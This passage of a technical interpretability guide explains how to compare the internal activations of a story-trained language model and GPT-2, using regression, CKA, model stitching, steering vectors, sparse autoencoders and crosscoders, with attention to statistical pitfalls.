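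A regression between two models of width 768 has 768 weights for each coordinate it predicts. With fewer than 768 examples, it has more weights than values to match, so it can usually match them all exactly and reach an *R*² of 1, even if model B's activations are random noise. That *R*² would not show that the two models' activations are related.

Adding examples reduces the problem only gradually. If the two sets of activations are unrelated, an ordinary regression from a model of width *p* has an expected *R*² of

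*p* / (*n* − 1)

on the data it was fitted to. With 7,680 examples, that is still 0.10. The ridge penalty helps, but the only reliable check is to fit the map on some text and score it on other text. On new text, a map that has learned only noise has an *R*² of about zero or below.

CCA has the same weakness. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a score that ignores every invertible linear change can't distinguish between models with at least as many dimensions as there are examples, as long as the activations are linearly independent. A Procrustes fit is less flexible, since a rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 free parameters and a regression has 589,824. It can still overfit, because random vectors in many dimensions have similar lengths and are nearly at right angles, so some rotation will bring any small set of them close to any other. To score a rotation on new text, the researcher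 keeps *Q* fixed and calculates the cosine similarity between *XQ* and *Y*, treating each matrix as one long vector.

The researcher should split the text by story, because if tokens from one story appear in both the fitting and test sets, the map is tested on activations from almost the same context it was fitted on. A sensible procedure is to remove duplicate stories, fit the map on one set, use a second set to choose *λ* and the pair of layers, and report the score on a third. The column averages should also come from the first set.

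CKA, RSA and neighbour overlap don't fit a map, so they don't need separate test text, but they still need enough text. With 768 inputs, two sets of unrelated random activations of width 768 have an average CKA of about 0.5. With 7,680 inputs, the average drops to 0.09. Real activations vary along fewer directions than random ones, so these figures are only a rough guide. Recalculating the score with increasing amounts of text until the score stops changing is safer.

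### Different widths and both directions

TinyStories-33M and GPT-2 small both have a width of 768, but the smallest SimpleStories model has a width of 128. CKA, RSA and neighbour overlap work across different widths without changes, because they compare inputs with each other within each model. But Kornblith and colleagues found that wider networks tend to have higher CKA with each other, so a CKA score for two models of width 768 isn't directly comparable with one for models of widths 128 and 768.

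A rotation can map one model's activations onto the other's only if both have the same width. If they don't, the researcher can add zeros to the narrower model's activations until the widths match, which leaves the score formula unchanged. The researcher can also first reduce both models' activations to the same number of main directions. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) used 100 directions. The reduction discards any information in the smaller directions, so the researcher should report how much variance remains.

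Regression works for any widths, but the direction of the fit matters. A linear map from the SimpleStories model's 128 dimensions to GPT-2 can only produce activations in a 128-dimensional subspace of GPT-2's space, so its *R*² can't exceed the share of GPT-2's variance in the top 128 principal components. If that share is 80%, an *R*² of 0.75 is close to the maximum of 0.80. A map from GPT-2 to the SimpleStories model doesn't have this limit.

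Fitting in both directions is useful even when the models have equal widths. Suppose a third model, C, gives (1, 0), (0, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 0) for the four inputs in the example. These are model A's activations with the second coordinate set to zero. A regression from A to C fits perfectly, but a regression from C to A explains only half the variance. The Procrustes score is 0.71 in both directions, so it doesn't show which model is missing a coordinate.

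The activations of GPT-2, the web-trained model, would probably predict the story-trained model's activations better than the reverse, because GPT-2 learned about more subjects. On story text, the difference could be small, or the story-trained model could even contain details that GPT-2 lacks. The result could also be unequal for other reasons. For example, one model may have more variance in directions that are hard to predict, such as those that encode exact positions in the text.

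### Stitching the models together

The methods so far compare activations without checking whether a model can use them. Stitching does check this. The researcher runs text through the lower layers of model B, converts the activations with a small trained layer *s*, and passes the result to the upper layers of model A. Both models stay frozen, so training adjusts only *s*. The result is the stitching penalty:

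penalty = loss(lower layers of B → *s* → upper layers of A) − loss(A)

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015, and Bansal and colleagues developed it further. The stitching layer must be simple, usually linear, because a powerful one could learn to do the task itself. As a check, Bansal and colleagues stitched the lower layers of an untrained network to a trained one and found a high penalty, especially when they replaced many layers.

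All their experiments used image models. In one, they compared a network trained on labelled images with one that had learned its features without labels. CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, which is hard to interpret. The stitching penalty never exceeded 3 percentage points of error, so the network trained with labels could use the other's activations almost as well as its own. They also connected the lower layers of a network trained on 25,000 images to the upper layers of one trained on 10,000. The combination made fewer errors than the 10,000-image network alone. Activations from a wide network also improved a narrow one, but not the reverse. Stitching therefore showed which network had the more useful activations, which a symmetric score such as CKA can't do.

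Stitching is easiest when the two models share a tokenizer, as TinyStories-33M and GPT-2 small do, because the upper layers need an activation for every earlier token. A researcher could train a linear layer on stories to connect the first two layers of TinyStories-33M to the last six of GPT-2, then measure the loss on new stories. A low penalty would mean that GPT-2's upper layers can use what the story-trained model computes.

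The penalty could be negative, because GPT-2 isn't specialised in children's stories and the stitching layer is trained on them. A negative penalty would not prove that the story-trained layers are better. To measure how much the extra training helps by itself, the researcher can insert a trainable linear layer at the same point in GPT-2, without replacing any of GPT-2's own layers, and use the result as the baseline.

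A model may not work without its massive activations. A map fitted without the first token may not produce the large values that GPT-2 has there, so a stitched model could fail for this reason alone. The researcher could avoid this by leaving GPT-2's own activation in place at the first token. A stitched model could also fail if the map has a high *R*² overall but misses a small part of the activation that the model depends on.

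### Carrying a direction from a small model to a large one

Another way to test a map is to see whether it preserves the effect of a particular direction. A steering vector is a direction that changes a model's behaviour when a researcher adds it to the activations. To find one, the researcher averages a layer's activations over prompts that show some behaviour and subtracts the average over prompts that don't:

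*v* = mean of *h*(*x*) over positive prompts − mean of *h*(*x*) over negative prompts

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, tested whether such vectors survive a map from a small model to a larger one. They propose that models with the same tokenizer and training data are related by an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant:

*h*ᴮ(*x*) ≈ *A* *h*ᴬ(*x*) + *p*

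They fitted a map from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B between layers at similar relative depths, using ten million tokens of text for the base models. They then used the map to convert steering vectors from the smaller model and added them to the larger one. One vector made the 9B model turn an unrelated passage into one about a dog-catcher and a puppy. Others were meant to make it write in French or in capital letters.

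A more systematic test used a direction that controls whether a chat model refuses harmful requests. A vector mapped from the other model worked about as well as one found in the target model, although each point on the graph averages only 15 responses. On most of the multiple-choice tasks tested, the shifts that mapped and native vectors caused in the 9B model's answers were strongly correlated.

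They add the constant *p* when they map a steering vector. This is odd because a steering vector is a difference between two averages, so the constant should cancel out. A researcher who repeats the experiment should try the mapping with and without *p*.

A correlation between activations can't provide this kind of evidence, because it doesn't show that a direction has the same effect in both models. But the result supports a narrower claim than the hypothesis's name suggests, because Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B belong to the same family and the hypothesis assumes a shared tokenizer and shared training data. Bello and colleagues leave open how large a difference in size the method can handle. They also mention concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues that found mixed or negative results for affine maps and mainly used a nonlinear one.

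This evidence is indirect for a story-trained and a web-trained model, because the assumption about training data may not hold for them. The experiment would be easy to adapt. A researcher could find the direction that separates happy from sad stories in TinyStories-33M, map it to GPT-2 small, and check whether it makes GPT-2's stories sadder. The comparison should include a vector found directly in GPT-2 and a random vector of the same length. If the mapped vector worked nearly as well as GPT-2's own, the two models would share a usable direction despite their different training data.

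### Overall agreement and local agreement

Wu and Khosla give the most detailed recent figures on how similar language models' activations are. They compared 16 models, including BERT, two sizes of GPT-2, and models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. None was trained on simple synthetic stories. For each sentence, they averaged the second-to-last layer's activations over the sentence's tokens.

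They wanted to know whether models that agree on the overall arrangement of sentences also agree on the details. Ordinary RSA can't answer this, because most of its pairs are sentences with little in common. They therefore gave each pair a weight *w* and calculated a weighted correlation of the distance ranks *u* and *v* in the two models:

Σ *w*(*u* − *ū*)(*v* − *v̄*) / √(Σ *w*(*u* − *ū*)² · Σ *w*(*v* − *v̄*)²)

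Here *ū* and *v̄* are weighted averages. If every pair has the same weight, this is ordinary RSA. In the main version, a pair counts only if one sentence is among the other's *k* nearest neighbours in at least one of the models.

On 10,000 sentences of web text, the overall score was about 0.53. It was about 0.31 among the nearest 2,000 neighbours and about 0.10 among the nearest 50. The models broadly agreed on which sentences were far apart, but much less on the order of close neighbours.

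Part of this gap may come from how the method selects pairs. It includes pairs that are close in one model but distant in the other, and these lower the correlation. Distances between near neighbours also vary less, so small differences have a larger effect on their order. Wu and Khosla show with artificial data that a score can be 1.00 locally and 0.14 overall, so the method doesn't force the local score to be low. Judging how low 0.10 is would still require comparing it with the score for a seed pair, since even two runs of one model may have different near neighbours.

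This result doesn't contradict *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which reportedly found that more capable models are more similar, and that after correction this trend remains for local neighbours but mostly disappears for overall structure. That finding is about how similarity changes with capability, so two models can still have low local agreement that grows with scale and high overall agreement that doesn't grow.

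Wu and Khosla also compared the models on sets of sentences that share one property. RSA averaged 0.48 across 150 unrelated sentences. It fell to 0.33 among sentences with the same syntactic form but different words, and was 0.50 among paraphrases of one sentence. The controlled sentences that a researcher might write to test a mechanism often share one form, so a lower score on them than on ordinary stories may be normal for any two models. The fair comparison is with another pair of models on the same sentences.

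Another of their tests shows that a high score may be weak evidence that two models represent meaning similarly. They gave one model a sentence such as "The president advised the doctor" and the other model the same sentence with the roles reversed. RSA barely changed, so the agreement on these sentences came largely from shared words. Changing whether a sentence was negated reduced RSA much more, from 0.43 to 0.18. Scrambling the words in one model's input reduced it from 0.47 to 0.22, but in the first layer, scrambled sentences scored almost as high as intact ones. A story-trained model and GPT-2 could therefore score well in early layers mostly because they receive the same words. To claim that both represent who gave the ball to whom, a researcher would have to test that distinction directly.

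### Similar activations and different predictions

*Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models*, a 2023 workshop study, found that models with similar activations didn't always make similar predictions. It trained small transformers of several sizes on an artificial language with a hierarchical structure, compared their activations during training, and tested them on several kinds of unfamiliar examples. The results varied with which activations were compared. These networks are closer to story-trained models than most in this literature, although they learned an artificial language instead of English.

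The finding makes sense because most similarity scores give more weight to directions with more variance. The direction that determines whether a model predicts "he" or "she" might account for a tiny share of the variance in a layer, so two models could differ along it and still have a similarity score of 0.99.

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) relates the Procrustes distance to what a linear decoder could read from each model's activations, such as whether a story is sad. It proves that, for suitably normalised activations, the distance sets upper and lower limits on the average difference between what decoders read from the two models. A small distance therefore means that linear decoders would, on average, read similar information from both. But this average covers many possible decoders, while a model's later layers depend on particular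 directions in its activations. The proof is thus compatible with the workshop study's result and gives little assurance about any single prediction.

Stitching and steering address this more directly because they test how a model uses the activations, but they aren't conclusive either. A low stitching penalty shows that GPT-2's upper layers can use a story-trained model's activations after conversion, not that the two original models would continue a story in the same way.

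Two models can also behave identically and still have a CKA below 1. Leask and colleagues point out that the activations of two such models may differ by an affine map and not just by a rotation. In the four-point example, model B's next layer could undo the stretch by halving the vertical coordinate, so the two models could make identical predictions despite a CKA of 0.86.

The simplest solution is to measure the predictions as well. For models with the same tokenizer, the researcher can compare their probabilities for the next token at every position in the test text. If *a* and *b* are the two sets of probabilities and *m* is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

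½ Σ *a* log(*a*/*m*) + ½ Σ *b* log(*b*/*m*)

It is 0 when the predictions are identical and at most log 2, about 0.69. This upper limit is useful because TinyStories-33M never saw many of the tokens in its vocabulary, and its tiny probabilities for them could dominate an unbounded measure.

If the two models' activations are similar but their predictions aren't, the difference may lie in directions with little variance or in how the later layers use the same information. Stitching can help distinguish these cases. If GPT-2's upper layers work well with the story-trained model's activations, those activations contain the information the layers need, so the difference more likely comes from the later layers.

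## Matching individual features between the models

A CKA score or a stitching penalty describes all of a layer's activations at once. It can show that a story-trained model differs from GPT-2, but not which concepts differ. By breaking each model's activations into features, a researcher can check, for example, whether both models have a feature for characters' names, or whether only GPT-2 has one for legal terms. Rare concepts are also easier to find this way, because they barely affect a whole-layer score.

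Language models seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. This makes neurons less suitable for matching features between models, though comparing them would be simpler. Sparse autoencoders are the usual tool for separating the concepts.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation *x*, the encoder calculates how strongly each feature *i* is active:

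*f*ᵢ = max(0, *w*ᵢ · (*x* − *b*) + *c*ᵢ)

The autoencoder learns the weights *w*ᵢ and the constants *b* and *c*ᵢ. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength:

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises feature activity, so most features are zero for any given token. The directions usually have a fixed length of 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. Another common design, TopK, keeps only the *k* strongest features for each token instead of using a penalty.

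Suppose a model has a width of 2, *b* is zero, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder can rebuild the activation (3, 4) as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. Both are exact, but the penalty is 7*λ* for the first reconstruction and 5*λ* for the second, so training favours the single feature.

Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) used a GPT-2 small dictionary of 3,072 features, four times the model's width, and allowed 64 to be active per token. Other researchers use tens of thousands of features.

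The encoder weights determine when a feature is active, and the decoder direction determines what it adds to the activation. The cosine similarity of decoder directions can be used to compare two autoencoders for the same model, but not autoencoders for a story-trained model and GPT-2, because the two models' activation coordinates have no shared meaning. The order of the features is also arbitrary, so feature 12 in one dictionary has no connection to feature 12 in the other. Researchers can either train separate autoencoders and match their features afterwards, or train one dictionary on both models.

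### Matching features after training

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, matched separately trained autoencoders in five steps:

1. Run the same text through both models and record how strongly each feature is active at every token.
2. For each feature in one dictionary, find the feature in the other whose strengths correlate with it most closely.
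3. Discard doubtful pairs, such as those with a correlation below 0.1, those that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and those with no word in common among their five most activating tokens. Discard pairs in which several features share one partner.
4. List the decoder directions of the remaining pairs in the same order in two tables, and compare the tables using SVCCA and RSA.
5. Shuffle the pairs and repeat the comparison to see how unrelated features score.

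In the fourth step, each row of a table is a feature, not a piece of text. The score therefore measures whether features have similar relationships in both models, for example whether the features for "king" and "queen" are about as close to each other in one model as in the other.

The clearest result came from comparing layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B with layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B. SVCCA was 0.70 for the matched pairs and 0.009 for random ones. RSA was much lower, at 0.195, though still far above its random score of 0.0004. Middle layers were generally the most similar, and the first layer of each model never scored better than chance.

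The 0.70 applies only to the pairs that passed the filters, typically about 20% of all pairs, with a range of 10% to 30%. The other features may have no counterpart, or the method may have failed to find it. For the Gemma models, Lan and colleagues calculated the correlations from 22,500 tokens of web text. A feature active on one token in 10,000 would appear only about twice in that sample, too few times for a reliable match.

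SVCCA may also capture only part of the geometry. If *n* pairs of features are unrelated, their correlation along a single direction has an average size of about 0.8/√*n*, which is 0.05 for 228 pairs and 0.16 for 24. When Lan and colleagues shuffled groups of 228 features about time and 24 features about emotions in two Pythia models, they got SVCCA scores of 0.05 and 0.15. Averaging over many canonical directions would have given higher scores, so their SVCCA scores probably reflect one or a few main directions. This would help explain why the RSA scores, which use all the distances between features, are so much lower.

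Comparing concept groups is still informative because the matched scores were far higher, at 0.59 for time and 0.83 for emotions. But not every group passed. In a comparison of Gemma-1-2B with Gemma-2-2B, 21 features about countries scored 0.39, against 0.17 when shuffled, and about 7% of shuffles scored 0.39 or higher.

As an untrained control, the researchers gave Pythia-70m random weights everywhere except in its embeddings and trained autoencoders on this randomized model. When they matched these with autoencoders for the real Pythia-70m, the similarity scores were very low and only 1% of pairs survived the filters. This supports their view that the matches depend on what the model learned and not just on which words the text contains. Comparing that 1% with the usual 20% would be misleading, because they trained their own autoencoders for this test on 100 million tokens, whereas the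 released ones for Pythia were trained on about 8 billion. With their own autoencoders, only 2% to 4% of pairs survived even when both models were trained.

### How much two autoencoders for one model agree

A match rate is hard to interpret without knowing how well two autoencoders for the same model would match. Paulo and Belrose tested this in 2025 by training autoencoders on the same data with different random starting weights. Delisle and Tan report that only about 30% of the features for Llama-3-8B were shared between runs in that study. In their own experiments with GPT-2 and four other models, Delisle and Tan found that 47% to 63% were shared. They counted a feature as shared if the other dictionary had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

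The match rate between two autoencoders trained on the same model is an upper limit for the match rate between different models. If two autoencoders for GPT-2 match on half of their features, a match rate of 40% between GPT-2 and a story-trained model is close to the maximum. A researcher therefore needs at least two autoencoders per model, and has to measure agreement within and between models in the same way.

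Lan and colleagues included a single-layer model trained on stories, TinyStories-1L-21M, but compared it only with itself, so their evidence about matching features between story-trained and web-trained models is indirect. They trained two autoencoders on this model, each with 16,384 features and a different random seed, and matched their features using 64,000 tokens of stories. The SVCCA similarity was 0.94 after filtering, compared with 0.004 for random pairs. When they matched features by decoder direction instead, the average cosine similarity was 0.9 and the matches were one-to-one.

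Their autoencoders for Pythia-70m agreed much less, with an average SVCCA of 0.376 between two seeds at the same layer. But the story-trained model had only one layer, and its autoencoders used a penalty on feature strengths, while those for Pythia used TopK. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with such a penalty share more features between seeds, so the higher agreement between the story-trained model's autoencoders may have little to do with the stories.

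The filters greatly affected the score in the TinyStories test. In one version of the matching, SVCCA rose from 0.73 to 0.94 when the researchers removed features that respond to full stops and padding. Removing features for seven randomly chosen tokens instead left it at 0.73. Reports that give a filtered score should therefore include the unfiltered one.

The text used to train each autoencoder may also cause disagreement. If the story-trained model's autoencoder is trained only on stories, as in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, its dictionary could lack a feature for legal terms just because the autoencoder never received legal text. For matching, both autoencoders should be trained on the same mixture of stories and web pages.

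### Features that split

Autoencoders also divide concepts into features differently. Suppose GPT-2's dictionary has one feature for dogs, while the story-trained model's has one for pet dogs and another for dogs that bark. Each narrower feature correlates only moderately with the broad one, and a filter that allows only one-to-one matches would remove both narrower features. This could easily happen if the dictionaries are the same size, because the story-trained model's dictionary has fewer subjects to cover and can use more features for each.

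*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes two features from a dictionary for Pythia-160M, one active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions are similar (cosine 0.74), but their encoder weights are not (cosine 0.21). In a sample where the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, they were active together only seven times. Adding either decoder direction to the model's activations in new prompts raised the probability of the same target word. Matching by activation would treat these features as unrelated, although they have much the same effect.

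The same study trained 162 autoencoders on TinyStories-1L-21M, GPT-2 small and OPT-125M, an open model of similar size to GPT-2 small, and evaluated them together with more than 450 released ones. It did not match features between the models, but it found that descriptions fitted the most active features, which a researcher would probably look at first, slightly less well than the rest. It ranked features by their average share of the total activity. To test each description, a language model used it to put three passages in order of how strongly they activated the feature, which guessing would get right one time in six. It ordered them correctly 61.8% of the time for the top quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The top quarter also had more near-duplicates, at 1.64 times the average for all active features. The difference in accuracy is small and didn't appear in every design, but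 it means that a strongly active feature doesn't necessarily have a clear meaning.

### Training one dictionary on both models

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning one set of features for both models. Each feature has a single strength and two decoder directions, one per model. Leaving out constants, a crosscoder calculates

*f* = *σ*(½(*E*ᴬ*x*ᴬ + *E*ᴮ*x*ᴮ))

*x̂*ᴬ = *f*₁*d*₁ᴬ + *f*₂*d*₂ᴬ + …

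*x̂*ᴮ = *f*₁*d*₁ᴮ + *f*₂*d*₂ᴮ + …

Here *x*ᴬ and *x*ᴮ are the two models' activations for the same piece of text, *E*ᴬ and *E*ᴮ are the encoder weights, and *σ* keeps only the strongest features. Training minimises the sum of the two reconstruction errors:

‖*x*ᴬ − *x̂*ᴬ‖² + ‖*x*ᴮ − *x̂*ᴮ‖²

The models can have different widths, as long as a shared tokenizer or the token-window aligner has paired their activations.

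To decide whether a feature belongs to both models, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions. The relative decoder norm for model A is

*R*ᵢᴬ = ‖*d*ᵢᴬ‖ / (‖*d*ᵢᴬ‖ + ‖*d*ᵢᴮ‖)

A value near 0.5 suggests a shared feature, a value near 1 suggests one specific to model A, and a value near 0 suggests one specific to model B. For example, if the lengths are 3 for model A and 1 for model B, the value is 0.75, which is hard to classify.

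The measure makes sense only if both models' activations have a similar scale. If GPT-2's activations were ten times as long as the story-trained model's, a perfectly shared feature would need a direction ten times as long for GPT-2 and would have a relative norm of 0.91. Ognev and colleagues found that typical activation length differed by three orders of magnitude among four web-trained models. When they chose features by adding up the models' raw strengths, Gemma-3 accounted for 93% of the total. Researchers should therefore rescale each model's activations to the same average length before training.

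### How crosscoders mislabel features

Crosscoders tend to favour shared features because a shared feature reduces the reconstruction error for both models, while a model-specific one takes up as much of the dictionary but helps only one of them. In simulations with known concepts, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that crosscoders learned model-specific concepts later in training than shared ones. A small or briefly trained crosscoder might therefore make a story-trained model look more like GPT-2 than it is.

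The form of the sparsity penalty also matters. In some crosscoders, the penalty on a feature is its strength multiplied by the sum of the lengths of its two decoder directions. Others join the two directions into one long vector and use the length of that vector instead of the sum. If the directions have lengths 1 and 0.1, removing the short one reduces the sum from 1.1 to 1, but it reduces the combined length only from 1.005 to 1. The first penalty therefore pushes small directions to zero, while the second hardly affects them.

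Delisle and Tan compared the two penalties on pairs of activations from a single model, Pythia-1.4B. The combined-length penalty produced no features specific to one side, and neither did TopK crosscoders. With the sum penalty, the number of such features depended on the penalty's strength. The table shows the results for layers 12 and 16, where a feature counts as specific to one layer if that layer's relative norm is above 0.9.

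| Penalty strength | Active features per token | Specific to layer 12 | Specific to layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,708 | 7.27% | 20.75% |
| 0.003 | 620 | 0.06% | 7.11% |
| 0.01 | 63 | 0.02% | 1.07% |

The share of features specific to layer 16 is 21%, 1% or zero, depending on choices unrelated to the model. These results come from one seed, and the true share for these two layers is unknown. Even so, a researcher who found that 20% of features were specific to GPT-2 should try other penalties before reporting this as a property of GPT-2.

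### Dedicated-feature crosscoders

Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated-feature crosscoder reserves some features for each model in advance. It has one group of features for model A, one for model B and one shared by both. It rebuilds A's activations using only A's group and the shared group, and B's activations using only B's group and the shared group. A feature in A's group has a decoder direction of exactly zero for B, so errors in rebuilding B's activations don't affect that feature during training.

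Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 were specific to one model. The new design recovered more of the model-specific concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts. It usually also produced more false positives, which were reserved features that represented either a concept both models had or no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this trade-off because they want to find unexpected behaviour in new models, and a person can discard false alarms later. The trade-off is worse for estimating how much a story-trained model and a web-trained model have in common.

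They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using a dictionary of 131,072 features in which 5% were each reserved for one model. They found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions among those reserved for Qwen, and one for American exceptionalism among those reserved for Llama. Increasing the first made Qwen's answers follow the party line more closely, and increasing the second made Llama assert American superiority. An ordinary crosscoder found only one version of the first feature, and it was less exclusive to Qwen.

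To check exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder, the researchers fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to convert a feature's direction into a direction in the second model. They added the original direction to the first model and the converted one to the second, and had a language model rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. Reserved features had different effects in the two models more often than the most one-sided features of the ordinary crosscoder, while shared features scored about the same in both crosscoder designs. The test still depends on the linear map. If the map is poor for a particular direction, the converted direction will fail to reproduce the original effect even if the second model represents the same concept.

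Even the ordinary crosscoder's most one-sided features were only moderately one-sided. The average relative norm was 0.89 for the 500 features that leaned furthest towards Llama and 0.83 for the 500 that leaned furthest towards Qwen. The cut-off of 0.9 that Delisle and Tan used would have excluded more than half of each group. A dedicated-feature crosscoder avoids the need for a cut-off by reserving features for each model, but the researcher chooses how many to reserve, so their number does not show how much the models differ. It would reserve features for each model even if both were copies of GPT-2.

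### Sharing a dictionary among several models

SharedSAE, a method by Ognev and colleagues, also learns one dictionary, but each model can use it alone. An ordinary crosscoder calculates feature strengths from both models' activations together, so it can't show which features a story-trained model would activate by itself. SharedSAE gives each model its own encoder and decoder. In half of the training steps, it scales each model's vector of feature strengths to length 1, adds the vectors and picks the 128 strongest features for all the models. In the other half, it picks them using the strengths from one randomly chosen model.

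The researchers trained a shared autoencoder on four web-trained models with between one and two billion parameters. Each model's features, used alone, explained an average of 80.3% of the variance in that model's activations, compared with 83.1% for autoencoders trained separately on each model. Feature strengths correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as they did when features from the separate autoencoders were matched afterwards. For a typical feature, about 31 of the 50 tokens that activated it most were the same in all four models, compared with 13 or 14 for the matched features.

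These figures show that a shared dictionary is possible for these models, but they do not show that matching features afterwards misses nearly half of the models' natural agreement. Some of the agreement comes from SharedSAE's training objective, which rewards it directly by requiring each model's feature strengths to reconstruct the other models' activations as well as its own. In an earlier, smaller run, removing this requirement reduced the typical correlation from 0.87 to 0.70 and the overlap among the top 50 tokens from 20 to 10.

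The features' meanings were also more similar across models than their uses. When a feature's description fitted one model's activations well, it usually fitted the other models' too, and scores for how clearly the description identified the feature had correlations above 0.9. Scores for the feature's effect on each model's output had an average correlation of only 0.48. A story-trained model and GPT-2 could similarly share a feature for sadness but use it to predict different words.

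SharedSAE could be useful for studying a story-trained model because a researcher can add a new model without changing the dictionary. Ognev and colleagues trained a dictionary on three models, froze it, and trained only an encoder and decoder for a fourth. The fourth model's features explained 98% as much variance as its own autoencoder did, averaged over the four choices of fourth model. A researcher could train a dictionary on several web-trained models, attach TinyStories-33M, and see which features it uses and which it lacks. The experiment would miss any features that only TinyStories-33M has, because the frozen dictionary wouldn't include them.

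### Very large activations

Massive activations can distort features as well as similarity scores. Delisle and Tan report that massive activations cause 97% of the variance in GPT-2's middle layer to lie along a single direction. A TopK autoencoder can represent this direction in many equally good ways.

Suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0) and an activation is (10, 0). One feature with the direction (1, 0) and a strength of 10 rebuilds the activation exactly. Two features with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) also do so at a strength of about 8.33 each, because their vertical parts cancel. A penalty on strengths would favour the single feature, because its strength of 10 is less than the pair's total of 16.67. TopK limits only the number of active features. If that limit is at least two, it does not favour either solution, so different seeds can lead to different combinations.

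Removing one of the two features changes the reconstruction from (10, 0) to (5, −6.67) or (5, 6.67). The remaining feature's vertical part no longer cancels, so the removed feature appears very important. Delisle and Tan found this pattern in real models. They ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In the five most affected models, including GPT-2, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another autoencoder training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. A researcher who used GPT-2's "most important" features to compare it with a story-trained model would therefore mostly be comparing features that depend on the particular training run of the autoencoder.

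The dominant direction also hides poor reconstruction. If it accounts for a share *w* of the variance and the autoencoder rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of the rest ≈ unexplained share of the total / (1 − *w*)

For GPT-2, an autoencoder that explains 99.6% of the total variance leaves 0.4% unexplained. Most of the recognisable features are in the 3% of variance outside the dominant direction, and the autoencoder leaves about 13% of that 3% unexplained. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the reported figure was 99.96% of the total variance, but 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction was unexplained.

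Crosscoders have the same problem. Delisle and Tan trained them on four pairs of activation sets, such as two layers or two training checkpoints, and only 3% to 4% of the top 50 features recurred across seeds. When they removed the dominant direction from both inputs before training, 83% to 93% recurred. All four pairs came from Pythia-1.4B, so nobody has shown how large the effect is for two different models. If GPT-2 has a dominant direction and the story-trained model doesn't, the features that reconstruct it would have long decoder vectors only for GPT-2. They would look like knowledge specific to GPT-2, although they contain almost no information about the text.

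Leaving out the first token reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. If one direction still dominates, the researcher can subtract it before training the autoencoder and add it back to the reconstruction. With an existing autoencoder, excluding features whose squared cosine similarity with the dominant direction is 0.01 or more works nearly as well. In the affected models, this exclusion removed less than 4% of the features, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 features recurred across seeds.

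### When a feature is missing from the story-trained model

An autoencoder or crosscoder can learn a feature only if its training text activates that feature. Choosing this text therefore involves the same trade-off between stories and web pages as choosing the test text. Jiralerspong and Bricken used equal amounts of web text and chat. Equal amounts of stories and web pages would be a reasonable starting point here. It also helps to record how often each feature is active on each kind of text. A GPT-2-specific feature that is active on stories is the most interesting, because the story-trained model's unfamiliarity with the text can't explain why that model lacks the feature.

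Most cases will be less clear. Suppose a crosscoder for TinyStories-33M and GPT-2 small learns a feature that is active on "claimed", "allegedly" and "supposedly". Its decoder lengths are 0.92 for GPT-2 and 0.08 for TinyStories-33M, so its relative norm for GPT-2 is 0.92. This could mean that GPT-2 learned to represent doubtful claims from news articles and that TinyStories-33M never did, but there are several other ways to get the same result. Children's stories also have characters who lie and pretend, so TinyStories-33M could have learned to represent doubtful claims too.

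| Possible explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little test text | Measure the feature on several times as many tokens | Its activity no longer looks specific to GPT-2 |
| The dictionary is too small | Train larger dictionaries with several seeds | A counterpart appears for TinyStories-33M |
| The stories use other words | Test sentences with "lied" and "pretended" | TinyStories-33M has a feature for these words |
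| The network is too small | Train a web-trained model of the same size and design | It lacks the feature too |
| The stories don't teach the concept | Carry out all the checks above | None of the other explanations holds, and the web-trained model of the same size has the feature |

Claims that a feature is missing from a model need more test text than claims that it is shared. Ognev and colleagues classified SharedSAE's features by how many models used them on at least 0.1% of tokens. Of the features that only one model seemed to use in a sample of 20,000 tokens, 22% kept that classification in a sample of 100,000. Another 36% turned out to be shared, and 42% fell below the threshold for every model. Of the features that all four models used in the smaller sample, 92% kept their classification in the larger one.

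Before training larger dictionaries, the researcher can test whether TinyStories-33M contains the relevant information by using ridge regression to predict the feature's strength from the model's activations. The feature's strength should come from an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 alone, since a crosscoder's strengths already depend partly on TinyStories-33M. Even an untrained model's activations will predict the feature to some extent, because they encode the word the model has just received, so the researcher should run the same regression on a copy of TinyStories-33M with random weights. If the trained model's activations predict the feature much better on new text, they contain relevant information that the crosscoder failed to turn into a feature, most likely because its dictionary was too small.

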